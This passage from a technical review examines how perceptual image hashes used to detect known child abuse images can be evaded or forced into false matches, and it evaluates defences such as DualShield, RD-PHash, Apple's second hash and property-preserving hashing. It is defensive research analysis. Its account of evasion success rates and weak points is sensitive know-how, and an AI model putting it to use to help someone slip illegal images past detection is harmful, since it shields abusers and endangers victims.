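| NeuralHash | 0.84 |

CertPHash stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees, and fell to 0.84 when a crop removed half of the picture's width and height. Its lead is partly due to the test, because many of the edits were of kinds used in its training and the other hashes were given pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. NeuralHash is designed for 360 by 360. The CertPHash network in this comparison was the one trained for 1 step, which had a certified rate of 79.51% at 8 steps, so the 0.98 and the 100% certified rate at 8 steps come from different networks.

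A high ROC-AUC also doesn't show that a hash is accurate enough to check photos against a long list. A hash could score 0.98 even if it ranked 2% of unrelated pairs as closer than any real copy. Each innocent photo checked against 100,000 listed images would then have about 2,000 false matches.

The researchers used legal explicit images as a stand-in for illicit content and mixed them with photos of celebrities' faces. They trained on 50,000 images of each kind and tested on 6,000 of each. The task was still to recognise edited copies of known pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the network can detect new illicit images. CertPHash averaged 0.914 when trained for 1 step and 0.911 when trained for 8, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash. The test did not include PhotoDNA or PDQ, the two hashes services use most.

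Both designs were weakest against mirroring, where CertPHash scored 0.72 to 0.76 and NeuralHash scored 0.60. The CertPHash network trained at 8 steps had a certified no-evasion rate of 100% on the explicit images at that size. No attempt to make its hash of a celebrity photo match that of an explicit image succeeded at up to 8 steps, but 0.04% succeeded at 16 steps and 21.28% at 32.

### The price of resistance

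According to the researchers' own figures, the certified training reduces accuracy only slightly. Networks trained for 4 or 8 steps produced slightly more false positives on COCO than those trained for 1 or 2, and detected somewhat fewer vertically flipped copies. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary network, but computing a hash takes no longer.

Without the collision term, the false positive rate was high, but with too much weight on it, the network missed more of the upside-down copies. When the researchers applied up to two benign edits in a row to each training picture, false positives stayed at zero in their test. With up to five edits, the false positive rate rose to between 4% and 10%, and the network found fewer copies. They suspect that the longer sequences made the hashes of different pictures too similar, and that the network would have needed more training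 time and a stronger collision term.

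## Defences added around an existing hash: DualShield and RD-PHash

A service that adopts CertPHash or DINOHash has to replace its current hash with a newly trained network. Two designs from 2026 instead add protection to an existing hash. DualShield changes how a service compares pictures and slightly alters the reference pictures. Sun and colleagues proposed it in the study that also retested CertPHash and DINOHash. RD-PHash adds one step to hand-designed hashes such as PDQ. Three researchers from Singapore and South Korea worked on both designs.

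### A majority vote over noisy copies

An ordinary system compares two hashes once, so an attacker only has to change a picture enough to move its hash just past the matching threshold. DualShield adds random noise to both the reference picture and the upload, checks whether their hashes match, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and takes the majority result. The random bit flips that Madden and colleagues proposed also made genuine copies harder to match, but DualShield's vote averages out much of the randomness.

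The method is called randomized smoothing. Given the share of noisy comparisons that match, such as 97.7%, a proof establishes how far an attacker can alter the upload before the majority might change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter answered this for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In the worst case, the boundary between match and non-match is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Only the noise in that direction matters, and it follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the noise level σ. If 97.7% of the noisy copies stay on the matching side, the upload must be 2σ from the boundary, because 97.7% of a bell curve lies below the point two standard deviations above its mean. Any change smaller than 2σ therefore leaves more than half of the copies on the matching side. In general, the certified radius is

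R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of matching votes and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts this share into a number of standard deviations. DualShield uses a noise level of 0.10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Share of matching votes | Standard deviations from the boundary | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 99.86% | 2.99 | 0.299 |

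The radius limits the total change to the upload, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. DualShield also adds noise to the reference, but this doesn't change the formula because the attacker can change only the upload.

It is impossible to run every noisy comparison, so p has to be estimated from a sample. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the usual method, which replaces the measured share with a cautious lower limit. Sun and colleagues take 5,000 votes and use a limit that has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being too high for any given pair of pictures. Their guarantee is therefore very likely to hold, whereas CertPHash's is certain.

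The second part of DualShield, hardening, alters a picture before a platform publishes it. The software can change each colour value by up to 16 steps on a 256-step scale. It looks for changes that make noisy and slightly altered copies match the picture by a wide margin while unrelated pictures still don't match. An attacker who downloads the picture gets only the hardened version, so they have to start from an image designed to be difficult to attack.

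### How much change does the proof cover?

Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes. With both parts in place, the average certified radius was 0.2987 for NeuralHash and 0.2993 for the other seven, compared with 0.252 for the vote alone.

These figures are so similar because the number of votes limits the radius. Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, the cautious lower limit for p is 99.86%, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven hashes reached this maximum, so the results don't show which of them is the most robust. Ten times as many votes would raise the maximum only to about 0.36. Stronger noise would raise it in proportion to the noise level, but would also make genuine copies match less often.

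A radius of 0.3 is tiny for pictures of this size. The test pictures measured 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values in total. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.3 comes to

0.3 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034

per value, which is less than a tenth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't even store such a change. If an attacker changed values by one whole step each, the proof would cover changes to about 5,800 of them, or 0.7% of the picture. Saving a photo as a JPEG normally changes far more than that. By comparison, the strongest CertPHash networks had a proof for changes of 8 steps in every value, about 90 times as much.

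Cohen and his co-authors also proved that the vote share alone can't justify a larger radius. A better guarantee would need stronger noise or knowledge of how the particular hash behaves. DualShield's practical value therefore depends much more on how well it withstands actual attacks than on this guarantee.

### Eight hashes under attack

Sun and colleagues attacked 300 pictures per hash, drawn equally from ImageNet, COCO and images generated by Stable Diffusion. They limited the total change to 40, 90 or 180. The smallest limit is more than 130 times the certified radius. The table shows the white-box attack success rate, averaged over all eight hashes, and the SSIM of the attacked pictures for the unprotected hashes.

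| Total change allowed | Average change per colour value | SSIM | Unprotected | Vote only | Vote and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.5 steps | 0.62 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 26 steps | 0.33 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 0.17 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Average | | | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |

The improvement is large. At the lowest level, the attack failed on every picture for seven of the eight protected hashes and succeeded on 0.7% for the eighth, SimDINO. At the highest level, it succeeded on 60% of the pictures for NeuralHash and 98.3% for SimDINO, but those pictures were badly degraded. The degradation would deter someone reselling a stolen photo more than it would an offender who only needs the content to stay recognisable.

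Weaker changes would have been enough to defeat the unprotected hashes. In the Darmstadt study, images altered to flip half of NeuralHash's bits still had an SSIM of about 0.96 with the originals. Even the lowest level in this test degraded pictures much more than that, so the results don't show how small a change would have worked.

The reliability of the protected results depends on how well the attack was adapted to the defence. The attacker knew the hash, the threshold and DualShield itself. But an effective attack on a noisy vote has to find changes that work under most of the noise, usually by averaging over many noisy copies at each step. Sun and colleagues describe this averaging for the hardening step but not for the attack. If the attack left it out, a better one could raise the 11.8% considerably. The researchers also call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

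In the black-box test, the average attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. Nearly all of this improvement came from hardening, since the vote alone reduced the rate only to 18.0%. The attacker could see the distance between the hashes but had only 1,500 attempts per picture, compared with the 5,000 that Madden and colleagues allowed and the Imperial group's eight million. The attack also seems weak, since it succeeded only 20.6% of the time without the defence. The result is encouraging for a service that limits attempts, but it doesn't show how well the defence would hold up against an attacker with many more.

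### The price in missed copies

The same study also measured how often each hash missed copies after benign edits and how often it matched unrelated pictures, so it is the most direct measurement of the trade-off so far. The arrows in the table lead from the unprotected hash to the hash with DualShield. C-PDNA and C-PDQ are the CertPHash networks that imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ.

| Hash | White-box attack success | Edited copies missed | Unrelated pairs matched |
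|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 0% → 0% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 0.5% → 23.6% | 0% → 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0% → 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% → 12.0% | 0.1% → 3.9% | 0.15% → 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% → 1.0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.05% → 0.3% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 5.9% → 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

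The last column suggests a less favourable reading of DualShield than that of Sun and colleagues, who conclude that it does little harm to hashes that are already easier to defend. The three hashes that lost almost no tolerance of benign edits are also the three that still matched unrelated pictures. For the other five, the share of edited copies missed rose from an average of 0.2% to 9.4%, and white-box attacks still succeeded 18.7% of the time.

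Even HybridHash's 0.3% would give an innocent photo about 300 false matches on a list of 100,000 pictures.

Most of the losses come from edits that move the contents of a picture. With DualShield, SSCD missed 79.3% of cropped copies and 69.0% of rotated ones, but none after compression or a change in brightness. This is probably because hardening adds a pattern that works only in its original position. Compression leaves the pattern roughly in place, while cropping or rotation shifts it, so the copy's hash moves away from that of the hardened reference. With the vote alone, SSCD missed 35.0% of cropped copies and 31.7% of rotated ones.

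The rotation was only two degrees, and the crop kept 90% of the picture's width and height. Sun and colleagues list stronger versions of each edit but report detailed results only for the weakest. The losses would presumably be greater for the cropping and rotation that people commonly apply to photos.

### Why unprotected NeuralHash missed nothing

The 0% for unprotected NeuralHash seems to contradict the earlier studies because the matching thresholds differ. McKeown and Buchanan found that only 1.2% of photos kept exactly the same NeuralHash code after a crop of about the same size, but the crop changed only about 6 bits on average. Sun and colleagues allowed 20% of the bits to differ for every hash, which is 19 of NeuralHash's 96. At that threshold, practically every cropped copy in the earlier study would match.

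Such a loose threshold should also produce false matches, but the test was too small to reveal them, with only 2,000 unrelated pairs drawn from 100 photos. If the distances between unrelated NeuralHash codes follow the bell curve that McKeown and Buchanan's figures imply, about one pair in two million falls within 19 bits. At that rate, a test of 2,000 pairs would probably include no false matches, yet about 5% of innocent photos would match at least one entry on a list of 100,000.

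A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but make DualShield miss more edited copies. The noise flips some bits in addition to those changed by an edit, and a copy matches only if the total number of changed bits usually stays within the threshold. Under the exact matching that Apple apparently planned, the noisy votes would almost always fail, even for an unaltered picture.

### CertPHash and DINOHash retested

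*DINOHash* presents adversarial training as a way to ensure resilience against adversaries. In the new test, white-box attacks evaded the unprotected hash on every picture at all three levels. Even the weakest attack made larger changes on average than the 8 steps covered by DINOHash's training, so the test partly went beyond what the hash was trained to withstand. But if the designers' own figures are bit accuracies, about 35 of 96 bits flipped after changes of only 4 to 8 steps, well over the 19 bits allowed in the new test.

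The results for CertPHash don't contradict its proofs, because these attacks also exceeded the certified size. The rates at which unrelated pictures matched are more worrying. C-PDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, so it would match an innocent photo with thousands of entries on a long list. C-PDQ matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs, so its perfect scores under DualShield are no evidence of robustness, because a hash that matches everything will also match edited copies.

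Yet the white-box attack had evaded unprotected C-PDQ on 94.7% of pictures, so a hash can be useless for telling pictures apart and still be open to evasion. The attacker found changes that moved the hash further than swapping in an unrelated photo did.

Yang and colleagues had tested CertPHash under quite different conditions:

| | C-PDNA | C-PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the original certification tests | Photos, 64 by 64 pixels | Handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels |
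| Original matching threshold | Distance of 1,800 | 90 of 256 bits |
| Pictures in the retest | Photos and generated images, 512 by 512 pixels | The same |
| Threshold in the retest | 20% of bits | 20% of bits, or 51 of 256 |

The training images are a better explanation for C-PDQ's bad result than the threshold. The threshold can't explain it because the retest used a stricter one than the original study (51 bits instead of 90), so every pair that matched in the retest would also match at the original threshold. If Sun and colleagues used a network trained only on handwritten digits, its training would have taught it little about how photos differ. Their paper doesn't make clear whether they did, so the 100% result may apply to that network rather than to the whole method.

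The C-PDNA result is harder to compare because its hash consists of 144 numbers, and it isn't clear how a limit of 20% of bits translates into a distance of 1,800. C-PDNA ranked copies well in the original study, but a looser limit could still produce a 5.9% collision rate.

According to the study, DualShield maintains or improves CertPHash's certified radius, from 0.2968 to 0.2993 for C-PDNA and from 0.1282 to 0.2993 for C-PDQ. This comparison may be misleading. If the original radii refer to pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 64 times fewer values than DualShield's, the same total change is eight times as large per value. In that case, CertPHash's own guarantee for C-PDNA is much stronger than the one DualShield adds.

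### Images that no platform publishes

Hardening requires the defender to handle a picture before the attacker does. This suits a photographer who posts their own work, or a company that registers pictures from its image generator before releasing them. However, hardening visibly alters the pictures. The hardened versions had average SSIM scores of about 0.74 for NeuralHash and 0.70 for DINOHash, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge visible differences in texture, even though they call the changes imperceptible. Weaker hardening would preserve the pictures better but give them less protection.

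Lists of known child abuse images are a different case. As *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* points out, hashes can't detect such material until someone has identified it and added it to the database. By then, unhardened copies are already in circulation, and no lawful organisation will publish a hardened replacement, so an offender can start from an ordinary copy.

A platform could harden every upload in case someone later identifies it as illegal, but it would then have to alter millions of innocent photos, and the person who uploaded an illegal picture would still have the original file. It could instead harden only the reference picture and keep it private. That might make ordinary copies match more reliably, but the study didn't test it, since the attacker in its experiments always started from the hardened picture.

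The relevant results for these lists are therefore those for the vote alone, which are much weaker. With NeuralHash, white-box attacks succeeded on 43.7% of pictures at the lowest level and on 71% on average, compared with 20.6% for the full system. The vote alone also missed about 13% of copies after mild edits, compared with 7.7% with hardening.

To vote on noisy copies of the reference, a service would need either the illegal image itself or a large set of hashes computed from noisy versions of it, but most services receive only one hash per image. Computing the votes is also slow, as Yang and colleagues had noted about randomized smoothing in general. At two milliseconds per hash, the speed once required for PhotoDNA, hashing 5,000 noisy copies of one upload takes ten seconds. Without a certificate, a decision could use just the 100 votes with which DualShield first identifies the likely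 majority, and would take 0.2 seconds.

A service with a long list would probably use an ordinary hash search to find likely candidates, then run the vote only on those. An image that evaded the first search would never reach the vote. DualShield also assumes that the attacker can't control the noise, which is hard to guarantee if the comparison runs on the attacker's own phone.

### RD-PHash: spreading the strength across the bits

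RD-PHash addresses a weakness in pHash and PDQ, which set each bit by comparing the strength of one wave pattern with the median strength. Most pictures have a few strong patterns and many weak ones, so most of the strengths lie close to the median. Jiang and colleagues call the distance from the median a bit's margin, and found that many bits have small margins, which makes them easy to flip.

Their remedy is to mix the strengths before comparing them with the median. Each new value is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights drawn at random once and then fixed. The weights form a rotation, so the combined strength (the square root of the sum of squares) stays the same.

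Suppose there are only two patterns, with strengths 10 and 1, and that the threshold is zero. A change of just over 1 flips the second bit. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the two strengths into

(10 + 1) / √2 ≈ 7.8 and (10 − 1) / √2 ≈ 6.4.

The attacker now needs a change of more than 6.4 to flip either bit. Flipping both still takes a change of about 10, because the rotation only redistributes the strength.

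This also limits what the method can achieve. After a random rotation, the 256 values in a PDQ-type hash should roughly follow a bell curve, so some will still be close to the cutoff that determines their bits. By this estimate, an attacker could flip the 71 weakest bits, just enough to exceed a matching threshold of 70, with a change equal to about a tenth of the values' combined strength. Evasion therefore requires a larger change than it did without the rotation, but still a much smaller one than replacing the picture's coarse structure.

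Jiang and colleagues tested evasion on 400 pictures, with black-box attacks and with white-box attacks in which the attacker knew the rotation. Across both kinds of attack, they report up to 71% fewer flipped bits with RD-PHash than with CertPHash or the unmodified pHash and PDQ.

Unlike DualShield, RD-PHash didn't make the hashes less tolerant of benign edits. On 1,000 COCO photos, it performed about as well as the original hashes after compression, blurring and changes in brightness, and better after cropping and rotation. This makes sense because ordinary edits also flip bits with small margins. The hash values didn't become less varied either. Jiang and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit is 0 in half of the photos and 1 in the other half, and 0 if it never changes. The average was 1.00 for PDQ with and without RD-PHash's rotation, compared with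 0.50 and 0.43 for two CertPHash versions.

RD-PHash seems to improve resistance to attack without the usual trade-off, though that resistance was low to begin with. The experiment measured the share of flipped bits, not how many images crossed a matching threshold. A 71% reduction would be decisive if it lowered the number of flipped bits from 100 to 29, but it is the best result, not the average. The claim that successful attacks would have to be visually noticeable therefore goes beyond the data.

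They acknowledge that RD-PHash has no certificate and that they tested only attacks that flip as many bits as possible, not forced collisions. They argue that this is the more demanding test because evasion is easier for the attacker. That is reasonable, but a service also needs to know how often forced collisions succeed. The slides from Jiang and colleagues list certification, a better choice of rotation and an extension to neural hashes as future work.

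Extending the defence to neural hashes may be difficult. NeuralHash already projects its features onto random directions, and this did little to protect it. In pHash and PDQ, the step from the shrunken picture to the wave patterns can't magnify a change, so larger margins force the attacker to alter the picture more. But a neural network can turn a faint pixel change into a large change in its features, which may overcome even a large margin.

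The paper is recent, and its evidence comes from the defence's own designers. ArtSec, a workshop held alongside a major security conference, accepted it in April 2026, according to the web page of Sun, who led the work jointly with Jiang. The paper stresses that the change takes fewer than ten lines of code. But existing PDQ lists store only the final hash bits, so organisations would have to recompute their hashes, as they would after any other change of formula. They would also have to agree on one rotation to share their lists.

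## Secret hashes, cryptographic fixes and human review

RD-PHash and DualShield are designed to make a match harder to disturb. An operator can also leave the hash unchanged and limit the damage from successful attacks. Apple planned to do this with a second hash, a minimum number of matches and human reviewers. Cryptographers have instead proposed changing how a system compares hashes or pictures.

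### A second hash on Apple's servers

Apple announced its second hash before anyone had forced a NeuralHash collision. The announcement came in a threat review published on 13 August 2021 (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021), five days before the extracted network appeared online. The second hash was meant to reject harmless images that someone had "adversarially perturbed to cause false NeuralHash matches", according to the passage quoted in Educated Guesswork.

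Apple's servers could not compute the second hash at first because they had no readable picture. Each photo's safety voucher contained its NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy, which Apple called a visual derivative. *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, by the cryptographer Benny Pinkas, describes two layers of encryption around them. The server could open the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. Opening it revealed one share of a secret key, and the server needed enough shares from the same account to reconstruct the key and open the inner layer.

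Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on that line. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A threshold of 30 works the same way, but with a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

The second hash could therefore run only after an account had passed the threshold, and only on the photos that had matched. Forsyth, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, concluded that harmless users would lose little or no privacy. His conclusion assumes that harmless photos rarely match. If an attacker planted enough forced collisions in someone's library, the second hash would protect the victim from a false accusation and would usually keep the pictures from human reviewers, but Apple's server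 would already have decrypted them.

This is a strong defence against forced collisions. The attacker would have to make each picture match the list under both hashes, without having the second hash or knowing which of its codes were on the list. Pinkas also notes that users got no direct feedback, so the attacker couldn't improve a picture by trial and error, as the black-box attacks do. The attacker could only hope that a collision made for NeuralHash also worked on the second hash. If one in 100 did, an account with 32 forced collisions would have about a 27% chance of sending at least one picture to a reviewer.

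The protection from a second hash depends on keeping it secret. PhotoDNA leaked through forensic software, but Apple could have kept its second hash on its own servers. An attacker who obtained that hash could try to match both at once. This would be harder than matching NeuralHash alone, but nobody outside Apple could measure how much harder.

### Why the extra checks don't stop evasion

The second hash only examines photos that NeuralHash has already matched, so it does nothing against evasion. It also makes the system miss slightly more copies, because it will sometimes reject a real one. If NeuralHash found 90% of copies and the second hash confirmed 95% of those, the system would find 85.5%.

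Apple could have caught more altered copies by running the second hash on every photo. That would have required either readable copies of all photos on its servers, which the encryption was meant to prevent, or the second hash on every phone, where someone could extract it. Adding hashes also doesn't reliably stop evasion. Hao and colleagues altered pictures so that they escaped a search system that combined five hashes.

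The minimum number of matches also helps an evader. Apple said the initial threshold of 30 contained "a drastic safety margin", according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. The margin protects innocent people, but it also means an offender only has to alter enough pictures to keep the number of matches below 30.

Educated Guesswork argued that Apple's design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade the scan, since anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. This is a fair defence of a voluntary storage service, but it would not apply to a messaging app whose users couldn't turn scanning off. Altering the pictures might then be the easiest way to avoid detection.

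Human reviewers were the only part of Apple's system that would judge what a picture showed, and they would confirm only that matching pictures were CSAM. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's argument that an unrelated image on the list would therefore have no effect unless someone also instructed and coerced the reviewers to flag it. Review thus offers some protection against planted list entries as well as forced collisions.

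### Adding SHA-256 after NeuralHash

The second hash leaves NeuralHash's output unchanged. Bhatia and Meng proposed scrambling that output to stop their own attacks, which relied on NeuralHash being approximately linear. Their fix passes the 96-bit code through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, and compares only the results. Two pictures with the same NeuralHash code still get the same result, but the avalanche effect makes the results for any two different codes look unrelated.

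The fix worked against two of their three attacks. It made the search for near-collisions much less successful, because an almost correct code now looked no better than a random one. The search still ended slightly above 50% agreement, as the best of many random results would. Accuracy in guessing which of ten classes a picture belonged to fell to about 10%, the same as chance.

The fix has no effect on the third attack, evasion, because a changed NeuralHash code also gives a changed SHA-256 result.

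Exact forced collisions still work too. An attacker with the network can ignore SHA-256 and make the 96 bits match, the kind of attack on an earlier stage that Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had described. The fix does help if someone steals a list that contains only SHA-256 results, because the Darmstadt attack needs the 96 target bits to measure its progress and the thief can't calculate them from those results. But anyone who has a listed image can still compute its NeuralHash code.

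With this fix, the system can no longer recognise near-matches. Apple's design would have lost little because, as Caudill explained, it relied on identical hashes to simplify the encrypted comparison. Other services would lose the tolerance that lets them find cropped copies. An operator could try to restore that tolerance by listing the SHA-256 result of every code close to a listed one, but allowing for nine bits of difference would take about 1.4 trillion entries, or 46 terabytes, per image.

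### Why 1.4 trillion codes are both few and many

The number of 96-bit codes within nine bits of a given code is

C(96, 0) + C(96, 1) + … + C(96, 9) = 1,442,055,121,565,

where C(96, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits differ. About 90% of these codes differ in exactly nine bits.

There are 2^96, or about 7.9 × 10^28, possible codes, so the 1.4 trillion make up 1.8 × 10^−17 of them. If photos' codes were spread evenly, an innocent photo checked against 100,000 listed images would have about a two in a trillion chance of matching. A service that handled 4.5 billion photos a day would have one false match about every four months.

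Real codes are less evenly spread. If the distances that McKeown and Buchanan measured for NeuralHash follow a bell curve, they suggest that two different photos fall within nine bits of each other about once in 60 billion comparisons, almost a million times the ideal rate. The same service would then have about 7,000 false matches a day, or one for roughly every 600,000 photos. That is still a small share, so the large number of possible codes gives considerable protection against chance matches.

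It provides much less protection against an attacker, who builds on each change that brings the picture's hash closer to the target. If hash codes were evenly spread, matching one of 20,580 hashes exactly by chance would take about 4 × 10^24 attempts. The Darmstadt collision attack took about 1,190 steps on average.

Accepting codes within nine bits would make a chance match 1.4 trillion times as likely as under exact matching. An attacker trying to match an arbitrary target would still have to change about 39 bits, down from about 48. The 1.4 trillion figure is even less relevant to evasion, where changing the ten bits closest to flipping is enough.

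### Hashing that preserves a distance

Property-preserving hashing tries to combine tolerance for small differences with a cryptographic guarantee. It starts with a yes-or-no question about two inputs, called a predicate. For example, P(x, y) could be 1 if x and y differ in at most t places and 0 otherwise. The system draws a hash function h at random from a large family. A separate procedure, eval, then receives only the two hashes and has to give the same answer as P. The scheme has to ensure that the probability

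Pr[eval(h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y)]

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the designers increase the scheme's security setting. In the basic version, the inputs don't depend on which h the system draws. In the robust version, an adversary with realistic computing power learns h first and then chooses x and y to cause an error.

Elette Boyle, Rio LaVigne and Vinod Vaikuntanathan introduced the robust version in *Adversarially Robust Property Preserving Hash Functions*, a 2018 preprint published in 2019. Their construction compared strings of bits using two thresholds. It had to give the right answer below the lower threshold and above the higher one, but could be wrong between them.

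Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, extended the idea from bits to pixel values. Their predicate separately totals the increases and decreases in pixel values between two pictures. The pictures match if each total is below its limit, where the two limits add up to t. For example, if three pixel values go from (100, 50, 20) to (103, 50, 18), the increases total 3 and the decreases total 2.

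The hash turns a picture into a polynomial. Each pixel i gets its own random number aᵢ, and a pixel with the value xᵢ contributes the factor (1 − aᵢz) multiplied by itself xᵢ times. The three-pixel picture becomes

(1 − a₁z)^100 · (1 − a₂z)^50 · (1 − a₃z)^20,

and the hash keeps only the first t + 1 coefficients. Dividing the second picture's polynomial by the first's cancels everything the pictures share, which leaves

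(1 − a₁z)³ / (1 − a₃z)².

The exponents are the total increase and the total decrease. If these two totals add up to no more than t, the extended Euclidean algorithm can recover this fraction from the saved coefficients.

This guarantees that an attacker cannot evade a match by changing a picture by less than the limits, even if they know every detail of the hash. The guarantee does not cover forced collisions. Asghar and colleagues estimate, based only on simulations, that two arbitrary pictures are extremely unlikely to match falsely, but they acknowledge that an attacker may be able to construct a false match.

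### How large and how slow?

The hash needs t + 1 coefficients, so a looser limit makes it longer. The table gives published sizes for very strict limits. For the looser limits that Asghar and colleagues timed, it gives sizes calculated from the formula.

| Picture | Total change allowed, per pixel value | Size of the picture | Size of the hash | Time for one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 0.1 steps | 6,272 bits | 749 bits | not reported |
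| 28 × 28, grey | 2.6 steps | 6,272 bits | about 19,300 bits | 0.08 seconds |
| 224 × 224, colour | 0.1 steps | 1.2 million bits | 258,889 bits | not reported |
| 224 × 224, colour | 2.6 steps | 1.2 million bits | about 2.8 million bits | 13 seconds |
| 224 × 224, colour | 35 steps | 1.2 million bits | about 38 million bits | over 4 minutes |

At the strictest limit, the hash of a colour picture is about a fifth of the picture's size but still 1,000 times as long as a PDQ hash. At every limit the designers timed, the hash is larger than the picture, which violates their own requirement that a hash should compress its input.

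The times are for comparing two pictures on one computer. At 13 seconds per comparison, checking one photo against 100,000 listed images would take 15 days. The researchers point out that the work is easy to split among many processors, but a messaging service would have to do it for billions of photos a day.

To reach even these speeds, they divided the larger picture into 1,000 blocks and compared each block separately. A service would have to decide how many blocks must match. If it required all of them, an attacker could evade detection by strongly altering one.

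Looser limits also weaken privacy. Anyone who knows one of two matching pictures and the random numbers aᵢ can work out the other picture exactly. A server doesn't need these numbers, so the researchers suggest not storing them there, but every device that computes hashes needs them. At the loosest limit in the table, an attacker with these numbers could recover a smooth block of sky or wall from its hash by using a plain patch of roughly the right colour as the known picture.

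### Small edits, large distances

The guarantee is useful only if pictures that look alike also have similar pixel values. Asghar and colleagues tested this on 9,459 photos from Imagenette. No two photos matched when the increases and decreases in pixel values were each limited to less than about 0.42% of the largest possible total. The table shows how far some changes moved pictures on the same scale. The last column gives LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of visible difference. A score below 0.2 generally means two pictures look similar.

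| Change to the picture | Larger of the two totals | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast up 25% | 0.53% | 0.02 |
| Contrast down 25% | 0.57% | 0.02 |
| Brightness up 25% | 1.91% | 0.03 |
| Brightness down 25% | 2.31% | 0.02 |

All four changes exceed the 0.42% limit, although the pictures look almost the same. NeuralHash handles such edits well, so gaining the guarantee means losing tolerance that an ordinary perceptual hash has.

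Raising the limit to about 2.6% would cover all four, but up to 2% of unrelated pairs would then match. The researchers suggest discarding the few images responsible. But 2% of the pairs in their collection is almost 900,000, and an innocent photo checked against a list of 100,000 images could have up to 2,000 false matches.

Cropping and rotation are a bigger problem, but the researchers only mention them and did not test either. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a photo differ by ten brightness steps on average. Shifting the photo sideways by one pixel then changes each value by about ten steps, with half the values going up and half going down. The increases and the decreases each total about 2% of the maximum, nearly five times the limit, though no viewer would notice the shift. Cropping 5% from each side and enlarging the rest to 224 pixels moves the contents near the edges by about 11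 pixels.

A system could apply property-preserving hashing to NeuralHash's 96 bits instead of the pixels. It could then still detect near-matches, which SHA-256 prevents. The hash could be short, though a lower bound that Holmgren and colleagues published in 2022 requires at least 41 bits for a tolerance of nine bits. But the guarantee would cover only the comparison of the codes. An attacker could still alter the picture until NeuralHash gave it a distant code, and the system would correctly report that the codes were far apart.

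### Matches that a person has to check

None of these cryptographic methods can verify that two matching pictures show the same thing. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends manual review of possible matches, and calls human verification important in high-stakes and security-critical uses, because perceptual hashes can return several matches or wrong ones and attackers can create collisions.

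The assessment is mainly about telling AI-generated media from camera recordings, and mentions PhotoDNA only as an example of hash matching. It ranks a perceptual match as the weakest evidence of a file's origin, below a cryptographic signature or a hidden watermark. If a perceptual match is the only evidence, the assessment recommends leaving the result to forensic specialists instead of showing it to the public. A manual check could raise confidence in the match.

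The recommendation is sound for forced collisions, since a person can easily see that a dog is not the listed image, but it is practical only if there are few false matches. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each picture could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, PDQ's estimated one million false flags a day at a threshold of 70 bits would require about 350 reviewers, and the 130 million at 85 bits would require about 45,000.

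To check a match, reviewers also need a copy of the image that the stored hash came from. According to the Microsoft assessment, storing a thumbnail with each hash takes far more space than storing the hash alone. For lists of child abuse images, access is a bigger obstacle than space, because most services receive only the hashes. Their reviewers can judge whether an uploaded picture is illegal, but they can't compare it with the listed image to see whether the match was correct.
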